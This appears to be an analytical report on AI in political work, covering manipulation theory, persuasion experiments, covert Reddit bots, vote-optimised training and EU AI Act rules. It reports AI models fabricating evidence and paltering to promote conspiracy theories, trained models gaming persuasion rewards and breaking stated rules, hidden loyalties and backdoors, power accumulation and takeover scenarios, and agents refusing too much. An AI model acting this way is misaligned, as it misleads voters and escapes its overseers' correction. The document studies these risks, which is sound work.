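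|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate and complete | No | No | No |
| Accurate but selective | Yes, if she can't easily tell that something is missing | Yes, if it leads her to think the noise won't be a problem | No, she reasons from incomplete facts |
| Accurate but copious | Only if it works in a way she doesn't notice | Only if it distracts her from what matters, or makes the case look stronger than it is | Partly, if she stops weighing the claims and goes by their number |
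| False | Yes | Yes | Not in the literal sense |

The false reply shows a serious weakness in the third account, since the lie works only because the resident reasons well. She wants a quiet street, is falsely told that the scheme will make it quieter, and sensibly decides to support it.

On Noggle's account, a deliberate lie is clearly manipulation, but his followers disagree about honest mistakes. Some say a manipulator must think the belief they are trying to instill is faulty, while others say it only has to be faulty. The difference matters for AI because models sometimes make up facts without being asked to. On the first view, an AI advocate that makes up a report by accident has misinformed the resident but hasn't manipulated her. If the campaign knew its model made things up but sent the messages unchecked, it may still deserve much of the blame a liar would.

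The selective reply is harder to judge, since people expect an advocate to be one-sided. A resident who knows that the bot works for group A can ask group B for the other side. A list of the scheme's benefits would have been ordinary advocacy if she had asked why she should support it. But she asked about noise, and the reply looks like an answer to that question. She has no reason to suspect that a report exists, so the reply is manipulative on both of the first two accounts. El-Sayed and colleagues list cherry-picking among the persuasive mechanisms that can harm people.

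A campaign can't justify the reply by saying that every message has to leave something out. The advocate has to leave out the drainage plans or the colour of the bricks, but that doesn't excuse leaving out the one finding she asked about. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses an analogy to answer a similar defence of "nudges", small changes in how people see their options. Passengers on a crowded subway train can't avoid bumping into each other, but that doesn't entitle one of them to bump a rival for a job out of the door so that he is late for the interview.

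### True claims that nobody has time to check

Replies that make many claims matter most in practice, because AI's lead over expert human persuaders comes largely from how many claims it makes. Hackenburg and colleagues report that 48% of the people who initially opposed the AI's position ended up supporting it, compared with 24–34% for the different groups of human persuaders.

In those experiments the AI made about 37 factual claims in a conversation that typically lasted 14 minutes. At two minutes per claim, the resident would need about an hour and a quarter to check them all. Suppose she has time to check only three, picked at random, and that one of the AI's claims is false and would change her mind if she found it. If the AI made 12 claims, as it did when the researchers slowed it to a human pace, her chance of finding the false one would be 3 in 12, or 25%. With 37 claims it would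 be about 8%.

In the third reply, though, every claim is true. If one of the 40 claims persuades the resident because it concerns something she cares about, such as places at her daughter's school, the advocate has given her a good reason that a shorter message might have missed. But if she gives up on following the argument and decides that anyone with so much evidence must be right, the reply still causes process harm, because 40 false claims would have led her to the same conclusion.

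People often trust experts they can't check, and a patient isn't manipulated just because she takes her doctor's word. But a doctor has a duty to the patient, while an advocate's duty is to its principal, so the resident has more need to judge the advocate's reasons for herself. Simon describes persuasion as giving people reasons that they can inspect and reject. The resident has time to inspect any one of the 40 claims, but not the case as a whole.

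In a note on technical language, El-Sayed and colleagues say that an argument its audience can't understand is closer to manipulation disguised as rational persuasion. This view extends naturally to an argument that the audience could understand but has no time to follow, at least when the sender could easily have made it shorter. The third reply is also at fault for burying the answer to her question. A reply that opened with the noise report and then made 39 other true claims would be tiresome but much easier to defend.

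Some evidence suggests that campaigns could send shorter messages without losing much persuasive effect. *Just the Facts* (2026) tested which features of an AI's arguments make people less confident in conspiracy theories. When the researchers told the AI to be as brief as it could while still being persuasive, its replies became about half as long and worked about as well. When it had to argue without facts, belief in the theories fell by about 7 points less on the 100-point scale. The AI did become less persuasive in the earlier experiment that slowed it to a debater's pace, but that experiment shortened the messages much more and also delayed them. The two experiments also covered different subjects. Still, a campaign could probably halve the length of its bot's messages and keep most of their effect, so a campaign that refused would need some other reason for sending so many claims.

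### Arguing for conspiracy theories

Volume would be less worrying if people could sense when claims were false. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments that tested this with 3,996 Americans. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated from 0 to 100 how likely it was to be true. They then discussed it with an AI that the researchers had randomly instructed to argue for or against the theory, and rated it again. In a separate check, 91% of the theories were rated false.

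| Model | Change in belief when it argued for the theory | Change when it argued against | False claims when it argued for |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with its safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 | 26.5% |
| Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 | 22.8% |
| Standard GPT-4o, with an instruction to use only accurate claims | +4.6 | −11.0 | 5.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 | 40.7% |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 | 82.1% |
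| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 | 88.6% |

The truth had no consistent advantage except where the researchers required accuracy. One participant's estimate of the chance that the government sprays chemicals from aircraft to control people's behaviour rose from 49% to 99% after GPT-4o supplied invented evidence. Participants in the first two experiments also rated the AI's arguments as stronger and more informative when it supported a conspiracy theory, although the combined ratings from all four experiments slightly favoured the AI when it argued against one.

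The truth had one advantage that the averages don't show. In the first experiment, 16% of participants moved by 40 points or more when the AI argued against the theory, but only 7% did when it argued in favour. It seems easier to make people wonder whether a false theory is true than to make them fully believe it. That is only mildly reassuring in politics, where a campaign may want only to create a little extra doubt about an opponent.

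*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) found a clearer advantage for truth. In participants' first conversations, AI persuaders succeeded 82% of the time when they argued for a true answer and 60% when they argued for a false one, which is still high enough to be dangerous. But those participants were highly confident at the start, and the truth helped more when people were more confident. Costello and colleagues chose conspiracy theories that people were unsure about. Most residents are probably unsure what a housing scheme will do to traffic noise, so the conspiracy experiments may be the better guide to local politics.

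Instructing the model to use only accurate claims cut the effect of arguing for a theory by roughly two-thirds, but didn't significantly reduce the effect of arguing against one. One reason for the drop was that in about 15% of the conversations where the model was supposed to argue for the theory, it didn't, and it often ended up arguing against the theory as it set out the facts. In the rest, it argued for the theory and had about 64% of the standard model's effect.

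This seems to conflict with the earlier finding that false claims don't make an AI more persuasive, perhaps because most policy proposals have plenty of true points in their favour, while a false conspiracy theory has few. If so, an accuracy rule would limit group A only a little, since there are honest reasons to build 80 homes, but would limit a campaign with a false case much more.

The instruction did far more to prevent the false reply than the selective one. Even without it, most of GPT-4o's claims in support of the theories were accurate, and the most accurate quarter of the standard model's conversations still raised belief by 11.5 points. Philosophers and psychologists call this paltering, the use of true statements to give a false impression. A fact-checker checking such a conversation claim by claim would find little to correct. The researchers asked the model to be both accurate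 and persuasive about something untrue, and paltering was a way to do both, though nobody told the model to do it. A campaign that gives its bot the same two instructions should expect similar results wherever the facts are against it.

When told to promote a theory, GPT-5.2 argued against the theory in most conversations and refused in others, so belief in it fell by 14 points on average. Only 3.6% of the model's claims were false. The other three recent models tried to promote the theory in 88–97% of conversations. Developers can evidently build a model that resists this kind of request, but a campaign could choose a model that complies.

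Corrections worked well. In the first experiment, participants who had heard the case for a theory then learned that the AI had misled them and had a second conversation that rebutted its false claims. Their belief in the theory fell by 19 points, to below where it had started. But this correction came immediately and answered exactly what each person had heard. A voter who receives a misleading text is unlikely to get such a correction, because the opposing campaign doesn't know what the text said.

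In the last experiment, participants also wrote social media posts and rated how likely they would be to share them. Conversations against a theory changed these intentions a great deal, while conversations in favour changed them little. People may be more careful about what they say in public than about what they believe, since sharing something false can damage their reputation. That caution would protect an election less, because votes are secret.

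### Why argue with a machine?

When someone disagrees with us, we usually defend ourselves, which gives us some protection against bad arguments. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments by Tomaino and Jung, published in the *Journal of Personality and Social Psychology*, in which people defended themselves less when told they were talking to an AI. Participants discussed matters of opinion, such as whether morning or evening is the better time to exercise. The researchers told some participants that they were talking to a chatbot and others that it was a person, but a language model wrote all the replies and always argued against the participant's view.

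People who thought they were talking to an AI argued back less and changed their minds more. Tomaino thinks this is because they saw no point in arguing. In pilot studies, people described AI as having either no real opinions or opinions that nobody could change.

Other research gives less reason to think that the label matters. PsyPost's *AI conversations can reduce belief in conspiracies* reports that such conversations work whether or not people recognise that they are talking to AI. Tech Policy Press' *Can ChatGPT change your mind?* reports that another study found little evidence that AI persuades because of who or what people think it is. People may defend a belief they care about against anyone, but not bother to defend a view about exercise against a chatbot. If so, AI labels would affect persuasion most on minor issues such as bus timetables, and least on issues that divide parties.

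On the hidden-influence account, a campaign would be manipulating voters if it chose a chatbot because people argue less with one, since it would be exploiting a habit that voters don't know they have. A campaign that uses a chatbot because it is cheap doesn't manipulate people just because they argue less with it.

### The Reddit experiment

The best-known case of covert AI persuasion took place on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum with 3.8 million users where people post opinions and invite others to argue against them. Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich secretly used AI accounts to join these arguments. They started 34 accounts, but Reddit soon hid the posts of 21, according to Ho (2025) in *Reddit slams ‘unethical experiment’ that deployed secret AI bots in forum*. The other 13 posted about 1,700 comments.

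Some of the accounts used false identities, including a rape victim, a trauma counsellor, a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter, and a former surrogate mother who opposed a ban on paid surrogacy. For some comments, the AI tailored its argument to the target's age, gender and politics, as guessed from their past posts. The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash* reports that the model was also told, falsely, that the users had given informed consent and that it need not worry about ethics.

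Users award a "delta" to a comment that changes their view. The AI accounts received 137, and the researchers' draft gave success rates of 18% for tailored comments and 17% for generic ones, compared with about 3% for human users. The Decoder counts 1,783 AI comments, which would put the success rate at about 8%, so the draft's rates must come from a smaller set. The experiment can't show how much the false identities contributed to the accounts' success. *How Far Did They Go?* (2026), which analyses 1,532 of the comments, examines identity as one way the accounts established authority.

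The forum's rules ban undisclosed AI comments, and its moderators learned of the experiment only after it had ended. They said they would have refused permission. The researchers replied that people had to be unaware, because studies with consent can't show how users behave when a malicious actor targets them. They also said they had read every comment to make sure it wasn't harmful. The information scientist Casey Fiesler called the experiment "one of the worst violations of research ethics I've ever seen" (Retraction Watch, *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns*, 2025).

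The university's ethics committee had advised the researchers to inform participants as much as possible and follow the platform's rules, but its advice wasn't binding. After the moderators complained, the committee gave the project's leader a formal warning. It also called the risks minimal and said blocking publication would be disproportionate. Reddit threatened legal action. The researchers then apologised, decided not to publish and permanently stopped using the data, according to Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study*. The committee promised stricter reviews in future.

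The university and its critics disagreed largely because the university judged the experiment mainly by its outcomes, while the critics objected to the process. There is little sign that anybody adopted a dangerous belief. Someone who changed her mind about sexual violence because a survivor disagreed with her had relied on testimony, which is often a good reason, but the survivor did not exist. All three accounts can explain what was wrong with this, provided that "bypassing reason" is not taken literally.

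Covert AI can also harm people it never persuades. Sarah Gilbert of Cornell University, a critic quoted by Retraction Watch, asked whether members would still trust that they were talking to people, and whether the forum could serve its purpose if they didn't. A real survivor who posts there now may meet more suspicion than before.

### Don't human campaigners do the same?

Human campaigners choose convenient facts, hide awkward ones and sometimes lie, but that doesn't excuse a bot that does the same. The resident has as much reason to resent a selective answer about the noise report from a canvasser as from a chatbot. The remaining question is whether any difference between canvassers and chatbots makes the same tactic worse when an AI uses it.

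Scale increases the total harm, but not the harm to each person. A campaign bot can hold as many conversations in a few days as a professional canvasser does in a career. A thousand canvassers would make different mistakes, and some would cancel out, but a bot that is wrong about the noise report may give everyone the same wrong answer. Leaflets also reach thousands of people, but with the important difference that opponents and journalists can read and reply to them, while they don't see private conversations. A campaign could remove much of this difference by publishing what its bot says.

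The speed of persuasion matters morally because it affects whether listeners can judge what they hear. A canvasser who talks quickly can overwhelm someone for a minute or two, but an AI can answer every reply with a long message almost instantly. Because it never gets tired, it could also keep pressing the listener long after a canvasser would have stopped.

AI's consistency can be an advantage. When GPT-4o argued for conspiracy theories, one added instruction cut its share of false claims from 23% to 6%. No campaign could change the habits of a thousand volunteers so quickly. But if a campaign asked those volunteers to lie, some would refuse or tell a newspaper, whereas a dishonest campaign using a bot needs to find only one model that complies.

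It matters less that an AI advocate can't be won over. A lawyer doesn't change sides because the other lawyer makes a good point, and few paid canvassers do either. But canvassers report what they hear, so a candidate may drop an unpopular idea after her volunteers hear the same complaint at 20 doors. A bot could pass on complaints just as well if the campaign set it up to do so. If nobody reads them, voters are right to think arguing with the bot is pointless.

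Disclosure probably matters most. Voters know roughly how far to trust a canvasser with a party badge, but they can't judge how far to trust an AI if they don't know they are talking to one or whom it works for. In the Reddit experiment, users thought they were talking to other members with experiences and opinions of their own. Susser and colleagues add that people might accept some hidden influence when they shop but should accept less in politics, where deciding for themselves matters more.

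Experiments by Tomaino and Jung suggest that telling a resident she is talking to an AI, but not that it works for group A, could backfire, because she may argue less than she would with a person. People who had read that ChatGPT was biased against their party argued back more, so a label that also says whom the AI works for would give her a reason to keep arguing.

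## What does political work do to an AI's alignment?

A campaign that wants an honest advocate needs a model that does what the people responsible for it intend, and keeps doing so once it starts work. Politics makes this harder. If developers reward a model for winning votes, it may learn to mislead people. An AI that is good at making deals could gain influence that nobody meant it or its owner to have. One company's model could advise several rival parties, or secretly serve somebody else. The people an AI should serve also often want different things. Experiments provide fairly good evidence about training and some about divided loyalty, but the worries about power rest mostly on argument.

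### Training a model to win

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to write campaign statements that simulated voters would prefer. The bargain in the title is success in a competition at the cost of alignment. The experiment had four steps:

1. The model read the biography of a real congressional candidate and wrote two statements for that candidate, with instructions to stay truthful.
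2. Another model, GPT-4o-mini, played 20 voters with different life stories. Each voter commented on both statements and chose one.
3. The researchers trained the first model on the statements that most voters preferred. In a second version, it also learned to predict the voters' comments.
4. The trained model competed against the untrained one on 1,024 new candidates.

| Model and training | Vote share against the untrained model | Statements with disinformation | Statements with populist rhetoric |
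|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, untrained | – | 5.7% | 26.7% |
| Qwen, trained on winning statements | 52.4% | 7.0% | 30.0% |
| Qwen, trained on statements and comments | 53.0% | 7.2% | 29.9% |
| Llama, untrained | – | 5.1% | 23.0% |
| Llama, trained on winning statements | 54.2% | 6.4% | 24.5% |
| Llama, trained on statements and comments | 54.9% | 6.4% | 25.0% |

Training increased both disinformation and populist rhetoric in all four cases. The paper's summary reports a 4.9% gain in vote share for Llama alongside 22.3% more disinformation and 12.5% more populist rhetoric for Qwen, a different model. The training that produced Qwen's increases raised its vote share by only 2.4 points. Those increases are also relative. Disinformation rose from 5.7% to 7.0% of Qwen's statements, or about 13 more in every thousand. That is a small change for one candidate, but across the 2.5 million texts that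 one vendor counted in 2026, the same rise would mean about 32,000 more misleading messages.

Populist rhetoric is harder to judge. In one example, the untrained model described a candidate as a defender of the Constitution, while the trained versions described him as opposing "the radical progressive left's assault on our Constitution". El and Zou count this as misalignment because it divides people and simplifies the issues, though they accept that populism can express real public feeling. A candidate who talks this way might think the model had done well. If he doesn't talk this way, the failure is clearer, because the model has changed his politics to please the audience.

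The simulated election leaves out most of what happens in a real one. Voters chose between two statements for the same candidate, so "vote share" means the share who preferred one wording, and there was no rival candidate or party loyalty. One model played all the voters. When the researchers gave the voters only an age, sex, income and similar facts instead of a life story, populist rhetoric still rose, by 14–25%. But the change in disinformation ranged from a 12% fall to an 8% rise, and averaged zero. The finding about populism is therefore more reliable than the one about disinformation. GPT-4o assigned the labels and agreed with human reviewers on 18 of 20 examples for each label, but 20 examples is a small sample for checking a rise of about one percentage point.

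El and Zou tested their method on people only in sales, where participants preferred the trained model's product description in 520 of 925 comparisons. Real voters might guard against false claims better than simulated ones, because they can check what a candidate says and punish one who makes things up. But the experiments with debaters suggest that listeners rarely notice which claims are false, so this protection may be weak.

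The closest thing to a replication is *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (Wei, Desai and colleagues, 2026), which trained small Qwen models to act as prosecutors in trials held at London's Old Bailey between 1674 and 1913. Each case came with a fixed list of evidence, which made fabrications easier to identify than in an open debate. Another model played a juror and reported its probability of voting to convict after each of three messages. The prosecutor's reward was essentially the rise in that probability.

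Before training, the smaller model raised a sceptical juror's starting position of 10% by an average of 49 points, and the larger model raised it by 37. After training, both raised it by 86. Invented claims rose from about one per case to more than six. The trained models also invented more when selling a house viewing or giving nutrition advice, which they had not trained for. Logical arguments were also associated with larger shifts, but the reward did not distinguish sound arguments from invented facts.

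Some of the inventions were probably not deliberate. As training went on, the models became worse at recognising that claims they had made up were not in the evidence. *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (2026) describes something similar in games where agents make public promises. Most of the models broke promises for a better payoff without any sign in their written reasoning that they had noticed. Written reasoning can leave things out, but a party would still be unwise to rely on its broker's own account of whether it has been honest. Training models to recognise their inventions may not be enough to fix this. Wei and colleagues trained their models to spot inventions almost perfectly, but the models misbehaved about as often as before.

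Instructions also failed to last. A list of acceptable and unacceptable strategies helped at first, but under further training the models used forbidden strategies even while their reasoning showed that they knew the rules. Penalties worked better. Leaving out a small bonus for correct formatting, the reward became

$$r = (\mu_3 - \mu_0) - 0.3\,n$$

where $\mu_0$ and $\mu_3$ are the juror's probabilities before and after the conversation, and $n$ is the number of different kinds of misconduct in it. Together with honest examples written by GPT-5.4-mini, this cut misconduct by 72% in the smaller model and 61% in the larger one. Their persuasiveness still improved, by 31% and 49%, but much less than when winning was all that counted.

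Under a penalty of this kind, misconduct is still worthwhile for the model if it persuades enough. If an invented witness raises the juror's probability by 40 points, the model gains 0.4 and loses 0.3, so it still benefits from the invention. Because $n$ counts kinds of misconduct, a second invented witness in the same conversation adds no further penalty. A campaign vendor that used such a penalty would have to decide how many votes outweigh a lie.

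Winning doesn't always require more deception. In the bidding contests of *Evolving Deception* (2026), explicit permission to deceive made agents deceive more often but didn't make them more successful. Some of the best performers won 80% of the time when the rules didn't mention deception and 66% when the rules allowed it.

A campaign that only instructs an existing model doesn't change the model. But if it tries a hundred scripts and keeps the ones that win over the most voters, that selection applies much the same pressure as training the model to persuade. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that training on users' approval may reward manipulation, so ordinary models may already have learned to manipulate people before any campaign uses them.

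### Power through honest deals

Even an AI that never lied could gain a great deal of influence. Binder (2026), in *Persuasion as Market Making*, argues that the easiest way to persuade people is to find something that is in their interest and show them the evidence. He compares a good persuader to a market maker, a trader who stands ready to buy and sell shares and gets rich by keeping a small part of the price each time, while the people on both sides of the trade also benefit.

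Binder's example is Lyndon Johnson's time as Democratic leader in the US Senate, as told by the biographer Robert Caro. The job came with hardly any formal authority, and the two previous leaders had lost their seats. Johnson treated all 203 committee seats as tradable. He persuaded senators to swap assignments so that they got committees they valued more, and they knew they had him to thank. He also learned who needed campaign money and who needed to be seen voting a certain way. Many senators disliked and distrusted him but still dealt with him. This suggests that being poor at building friendships could hinder an AI party whip less than one would expect.

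An AI could keep track of far more people than Johnson did, and each deal could bring it more information and access for the next one. A ban on lying wouldn't prevent this buildup, since everything the AI told people could be true. Requiring its principals to ratify each deal might not prevent it either, because they would have good reason to approve each one.

Suppose an AI broker offers each of a legislature's 100 members a deal worth 3 points. Each accepted deal also makes the broker slightly more powerful, and every member loses 0.05 points as a result. Accepting leaves a member 2.95 points better off than refusing, whatever the others do. But if all 100 accept, each gains 3 points and loses 5. A member who saw this coming and was the only one to refuse would be even worse off, because she would lose 4.95 points from the others' deals and gain nothing.

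The argument applies both to an AI that wants power and to one that only collects it for its owner. It doesn't show that current models want power, so for now the owner is the more realistic concern. But if a model did have its own aims, its political skill would be a problem for its supervisors. Hackenburg and colleagues note that a misaligned system could use persuasion on its auditors.

Competition might limit a broker's power. Rival brokers would have to offer better terms, and each legislator could use her own AI to compare them. Binder isn't sure this would last, because the broker that knows most finds the best trades and can use what it gains to learn more. It might also help if the legislature kept the records itself and used a fresh copy of the AI for each negotiation, so that the broker couldn't carry debts and secrets from one deal to the next, as Johnson did. The legislature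 would lose some good trades, since a broker finds them by knowing what many people want.

### One supplier, many parties

Even if rival parties all had equally good AI, they could still depend on the same company. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that developers could then give one side an advantage by choosing which positions their models will argue for.

A shared model can do damage without anyone intending it. In the council of nine, any two of the three groups can pass a proposal. Suppose each group asks an AI whether a scheme is affordable and follows its advice, and each AI wrongly approves one unaffordable scheme in ten. If the groups use different models whose mistakes are unrelated, the chance that at least two are wrong about the same scheme is

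$$3 \times 0.1^2 \times 0.9 + 0.1^3 = 0.028$$

or just under 3%. If all three use the same model and get the same answer, the chance is 10%. Models from different companies probably share some mistakes, so the real benefit of variety would be smaller. Still, using a second supplier is a cheap precaution.

Deliberate control would be worse. *AI Integrity* (2026) distinguishes systematic ideological bias from backdoors (hidden triggers that change a model's behaviour) and secret loyalties (where a model covertly serves someone other than its user). It argues that developers' own tests are not enough and calls for independent oversight. It also concedes that any judgment of neutrality is partly subjective, so a government that tested models for bias could easily use the test as a political weapon.

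Secret loyalties are also central to the fear of AI-enabled coups. Rose Hadshar, a researcher at Forethought, said in an interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi recorded in December 2025 that coups have always needed the cooperation of many people, any of whom could refuse. A head of state whose armed forces relied on AI loyal to him personally, or a company executive who had built hidden loyalties into a government's systems, would need far fewer people. Hadshar thinks power could also become concentrated without a coup. Elections would continue, but biased AI systems run by large technology companies would help parties choose their candidates, so voters would choose among people those companies found acceptable.

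*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes how this could happen without anyone intending it. Governments look after citizens partly because they need them as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Oil-rich states that don't need tax revenue tend to listen to their citizens less. If AI did most of the work and produced most of the revenue, other governments could also become less responsive. Politicians would still formally make the decisions, but they would ask AI which laws to pass, how to write them and what existing laws mean. The paper concludes that aligning each AI system with its designers' intentions would not be enough. Every AI adviser could serve its politician faithfully while politicians as a group became less dependent on voters.

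The obvious objection is that almost everyone would lose from such a change, so they would resist it. Hadshar replies that people might not notice in time, and that powerful people might accept generous payments to go along with it. She favours giving legislatures, courts and journalists access to the best AI, so that it isn't limited to governments and companies. She also says that if AI stopped improving now, she would expect only the moderate concentration of power familiar from history. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), which criticises two of the gradual scenarios, including the one by Kulveit and colleagues, notes that such accounts all assume uninterrupted technical progress. Recent progress makes that assumption fairly reasonable, but the scenarios also need AI to replace most human work and politicians to do nothing about it for years. They justify watching how much parties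 and ministries depend on AI, but are only a weak reason to stop a councillor from using it to draft a motion.

### Whose instructions?

Alignment is harder to define when the people responsible for an AI disagree. For example, no reply to the resident who asked group A's advocate about noise from the new housing will satisfy everyone involved. Group A's leader wants the advocate to say nothing about the consultant's report. The councillor for the resident's street wants it to mention the report, because she will have to face the residents later. The resident wants a straight answer, and so does anyone who cares about a fair consultation. The company that made the model may forbid it to deceive people.

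*AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* (2026) borrows a description of alignment as an arrangement among the AI, its user, its developer and society. The developer chose all the features that the user relies on and can change any of them later. A political party that hires a human adviser doesn't usually have to worry that someone else will change the adviser's character overnight.

One possible answer comes from the law on human agents, who owe loyalty to the person they act for. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) suggests that an AI agent should likewise be loyal to its principal except when that would mean breaking the law. By this standard, a company makes an agent disloyal if it secretly instructs the agent to act against its user's interests, and so does a developer whose own idea of harmlessness deprives the user of a benefit. This standard works reasonably well for booking a flight,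 but it permits too much in politics, because a lot of misleading campaigning is legal. The resident would welcome a developer's rule against deceiving her, even if group A's leader thought the rule made the agent disloyal.

Models have difficulty staying loyal even to a single principal. *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (Li and Shi, 2026) tested 13 models that had to act for one person while talking to another. In one case, an agent sells a used car for an owner who would accept $12,000 but wants to keep that secret. The agent fails if it reveals the figure or the owner's eagerness to sell, or if it gives in to an ultimatum of $11,500. It also fails if it refuses the owner's reasonable requests, such as summarising her notes, so a model can't pass by refusing everything.

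Nine models failed in no more than about 20% of cases, and three failed in 54–75%, nearly always because they refused too much. Li and Shi tried seven ranked rules and trained smaller models to copy a better one. These methods reduced leaks but increased refusals, or the reverse, and none made both low. The cases were commercial, and Li works for Pine AI, which sells agents that negotiate bills. A coalition broker would face the same pressure with more at stake. It would have to keep group C from learning the worst deal A would accept, but if it also hid its offers from A's own councillors, they couldn't ratify the deal.

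The test also gave each agent a principal who knew what she wanted, but the members of a party rarely all want the same thing. Two of group A's four councillors might accept the smaller scheme while the other two would rather lose the vote. An agent loyal to the group would then have to decide which pair to follow.

### From drafter to office-holder

The four concerns apply to some political roles much more than to others.

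| Role | Training to win | Power through deals | Shared or hidden control | Conflict among principals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drafter | Slight, unless its maker trains it on texts that won votes | Slight | Moderate, if many politicians use one model and edit little | Slight, because a politician chooses the final text |
| Advocate | Serious | Slight | Moderate | Serious when the campaign wants to mislead its listeners |
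| Personal delegate | Slight | Slight for one delegate | Serious if millions of citizens use one model | Moderate, between citizen and developer |
| Mediator | Moderate, if its reward is agreement at any price | Moderate, since it learns what every side wants | Serious, because every side relies on it | Serious |
| Coalition broker | Serious | Serious | Serious | Serious |
| Office-holder | Serious if its reward is public approval | Serious | Very serious, because its decisions bind everyone | Very serious |

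The main weakness of an AI drafter is that many politicians may end up with the same ideas. One councillor who signs a slanted motion does little harm, and her colleagues can vote against it. If the same slant appears in every party's motions, there may be nobody left to object. An AI that holds office has every problem at once, and its decisions may already have taken effect by the time anyone detects a hidden loyalty.

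### Refusing all political work

A developer could avoid most of these problems by making its models refuse all political work. Such a rule would at least treat all parties alike. A developer whose models helped only some causes would be using the leverage that Hackenburg and colleagues describe.

If only careful developers refuse political work, parties will get their AI advocates from careless ones. When El and Zou tried to train GPT-4o-mini on election content, OpenAI's system rejected the job. They trained Qwen and Llama instead, which anyone can download.

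"Someone else will do it" is usually a poor excuse, because it would justify almost anything. It is more convincing when a careful model would do less harm than its replacement. For example, a campaign with a reasonable case for 80 new homes will probably mislead fewer people if it uses a model that sticks to the facts. But if the job is to invent a scandal about an opponent, a careful model would not make the work less harmful, and refusing might leave the campaign with a worse tool.

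Refusing political work can also weaken an AI's alignment. Li and Shi's results show how a model that avoids every risk can fail the people it works for. A model trained to stay away from politics might also refuse to summarise a bill for a citizen.

The other argument for allowing some political work is that it would produce evidence that simulations cannot provide. An AI could negotiate small matters between real parties, with people observing it and ratifying every deal. Those people could record which promises the AI kept and what it did when its principal asked it to mislead someone.

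It would take many such negotiations to show that betrayal is rare. If a broker behaves well in all of $n$ similar, unrelated negotiations, the 95% upper confidence limit on its betrayal rate is about $3/n$. After 300 clean negotiations, the true rate could still be as high as 1%. A council that held 20 negotiations a year would need 15 years to reach 300, and would have to start again whenever the developer replaced the model. A hundred such councils that used the same version and shared their records could reach 300 in about eight weeks, but they would learn only how the broker behaves when the stakes are low, as in a negotiation over a bus route.

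## What do laws and developers' rules allow now?

A council could probably try using an AI to broker a deal on a bus route in December 2026 without breaking any law, as long as its councillors ratified the deal. Lawmakers have concentrated on AI that speaks to voters. In the European Union such a system must now disclose that it is an AI, but stricter duties for systems meant to influence votes won't start until December 2027. In the United States the rules depend on the state and on whether the AI is used for phone calls, texts or videos. Some developers forbid campaign work that the law allows, although their models usually do it when asked.

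### Speaking to European voters

The EU's AI Act bans a few uses of AI, places heavier duties on "high-risk" systems, and requires many others to be identified as AI. Lawmakers amended the Act in 2026 and postponed several duties. One reason was that the bodies writing the technical standards had missed their deadlines, according to the European Parliament's timeline, *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026). The amendments took effect on 27 July 2026 (Lewis Silkin, 2026).

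| Rule | What it covers | Start date |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on harmful manipulation | Subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques that distort behaviour and cause significant harm | 2 February 2025 |
| Disclosure | AI systems that interact directly with people | 2 August 2026 |
| Machine-readable marking | Systems that generate text, images, audio or video | 2 August 2026, or 2 December 2026 for systems already on the market |
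| High-risk duties | Systems meant to influence elections, referendums or how people vote in them | 2 December 2027, postponed from 2 August 2026 |

The ban applies to both the company that supplies a system and the campaign that uses it, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* explains. But it requires significant harm, which can be physical, psychological, financial or economic, according to the law firm Arthur Cox. Suppose group A's advocate invents a report that the resident's street will become quieter, and she supports the housing scheme because of it. El-Sayed and colleagues would call this process harm, but the ban also requires a serious outcome, such as a large fall in the value of her home, and that the lie caused it.

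The number of people affected counts towards significance, so regulators would have a stronger case against a bot that lied to a million voters. They have little to guide them, because the Commission's guidelines on the ban lack concrete election examples, as the European Partnership for Democracy complained. The ban does not cover lawful persuasion, and Inside Privacy quotes the Commission's view that using AI to personalise advertisements is "not inherently manipulative".

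The high-risk category fits political work much better. Companies can sell a high-risk system in the EU only after a risk assessment. The European Commission's *Administration of justice and democratic processes* gives examples, which fit fairly well into the roles of drafter, advocate and delegate.

| System | Closest role | High-risk? |
|---|---|---|
| A generator of slogans that party staff review and send out | Drafter | No |
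| A tool that checks the tone of campaign texts people have written | Drafter | Exempt, because it only improves finished human work |
| A chatbot that persuades voters to support a candidate or policy | Advocate | Yes |
| A system that targets and delivers political advertisements | Advocate | Yes |
| A tool that asks a voter's views and recommends a party | Personal delegate | Yes |
| An election authority's neutral chatbot about polling times | None | No |

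In the wording that the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, the category covers only elections and referendums. An AI that lobbies a councillor or brokers the trade between A and C seems to fall outside the category, because it influences votes inside the council. The advocate that discusses housing with residents is harder to classify. The Commission's example includes persuading voters to support a policy, but on the assumption that this will eventually affect how they vote.

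General assistants are also hard to classify. The European Partnership for Democracy's *Intentionality Unlocked* analyses the Commission's draft guidelines, which leave a chatbot outside the category if it has sufficient safeguards, such as refusing to give voting advice. A chatbot without such safeguards could count as a voter-advice tool. The organisation calls this point "somewhat buried" and wants the Commission to specify which safeguards are sufficient. It also worries about systems that analyse voters' data for a campaign without interacting with them, as Cambridge Analytica did. The Commission planned to adopt the final guidelines by the end of 2026.

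The delay gives vendors a reason to launch early. According to the law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a system on the market before 2 December 2027 will face the high-risk duties only if its maker substantially modifies it afterwards. A vendor that replaces the language model inside its canvassing bot might lose this protection, so the exemption may be less useful for AI than for products that change slowly.

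### The duty to disclose

Since August, EU law has required suppliers to design conversational AI so that people know they are dealing with a machine, unless this is obvious. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), agents that carry out tasks such as managing correspondence or negotiating contracts must also disclose whom they act for.

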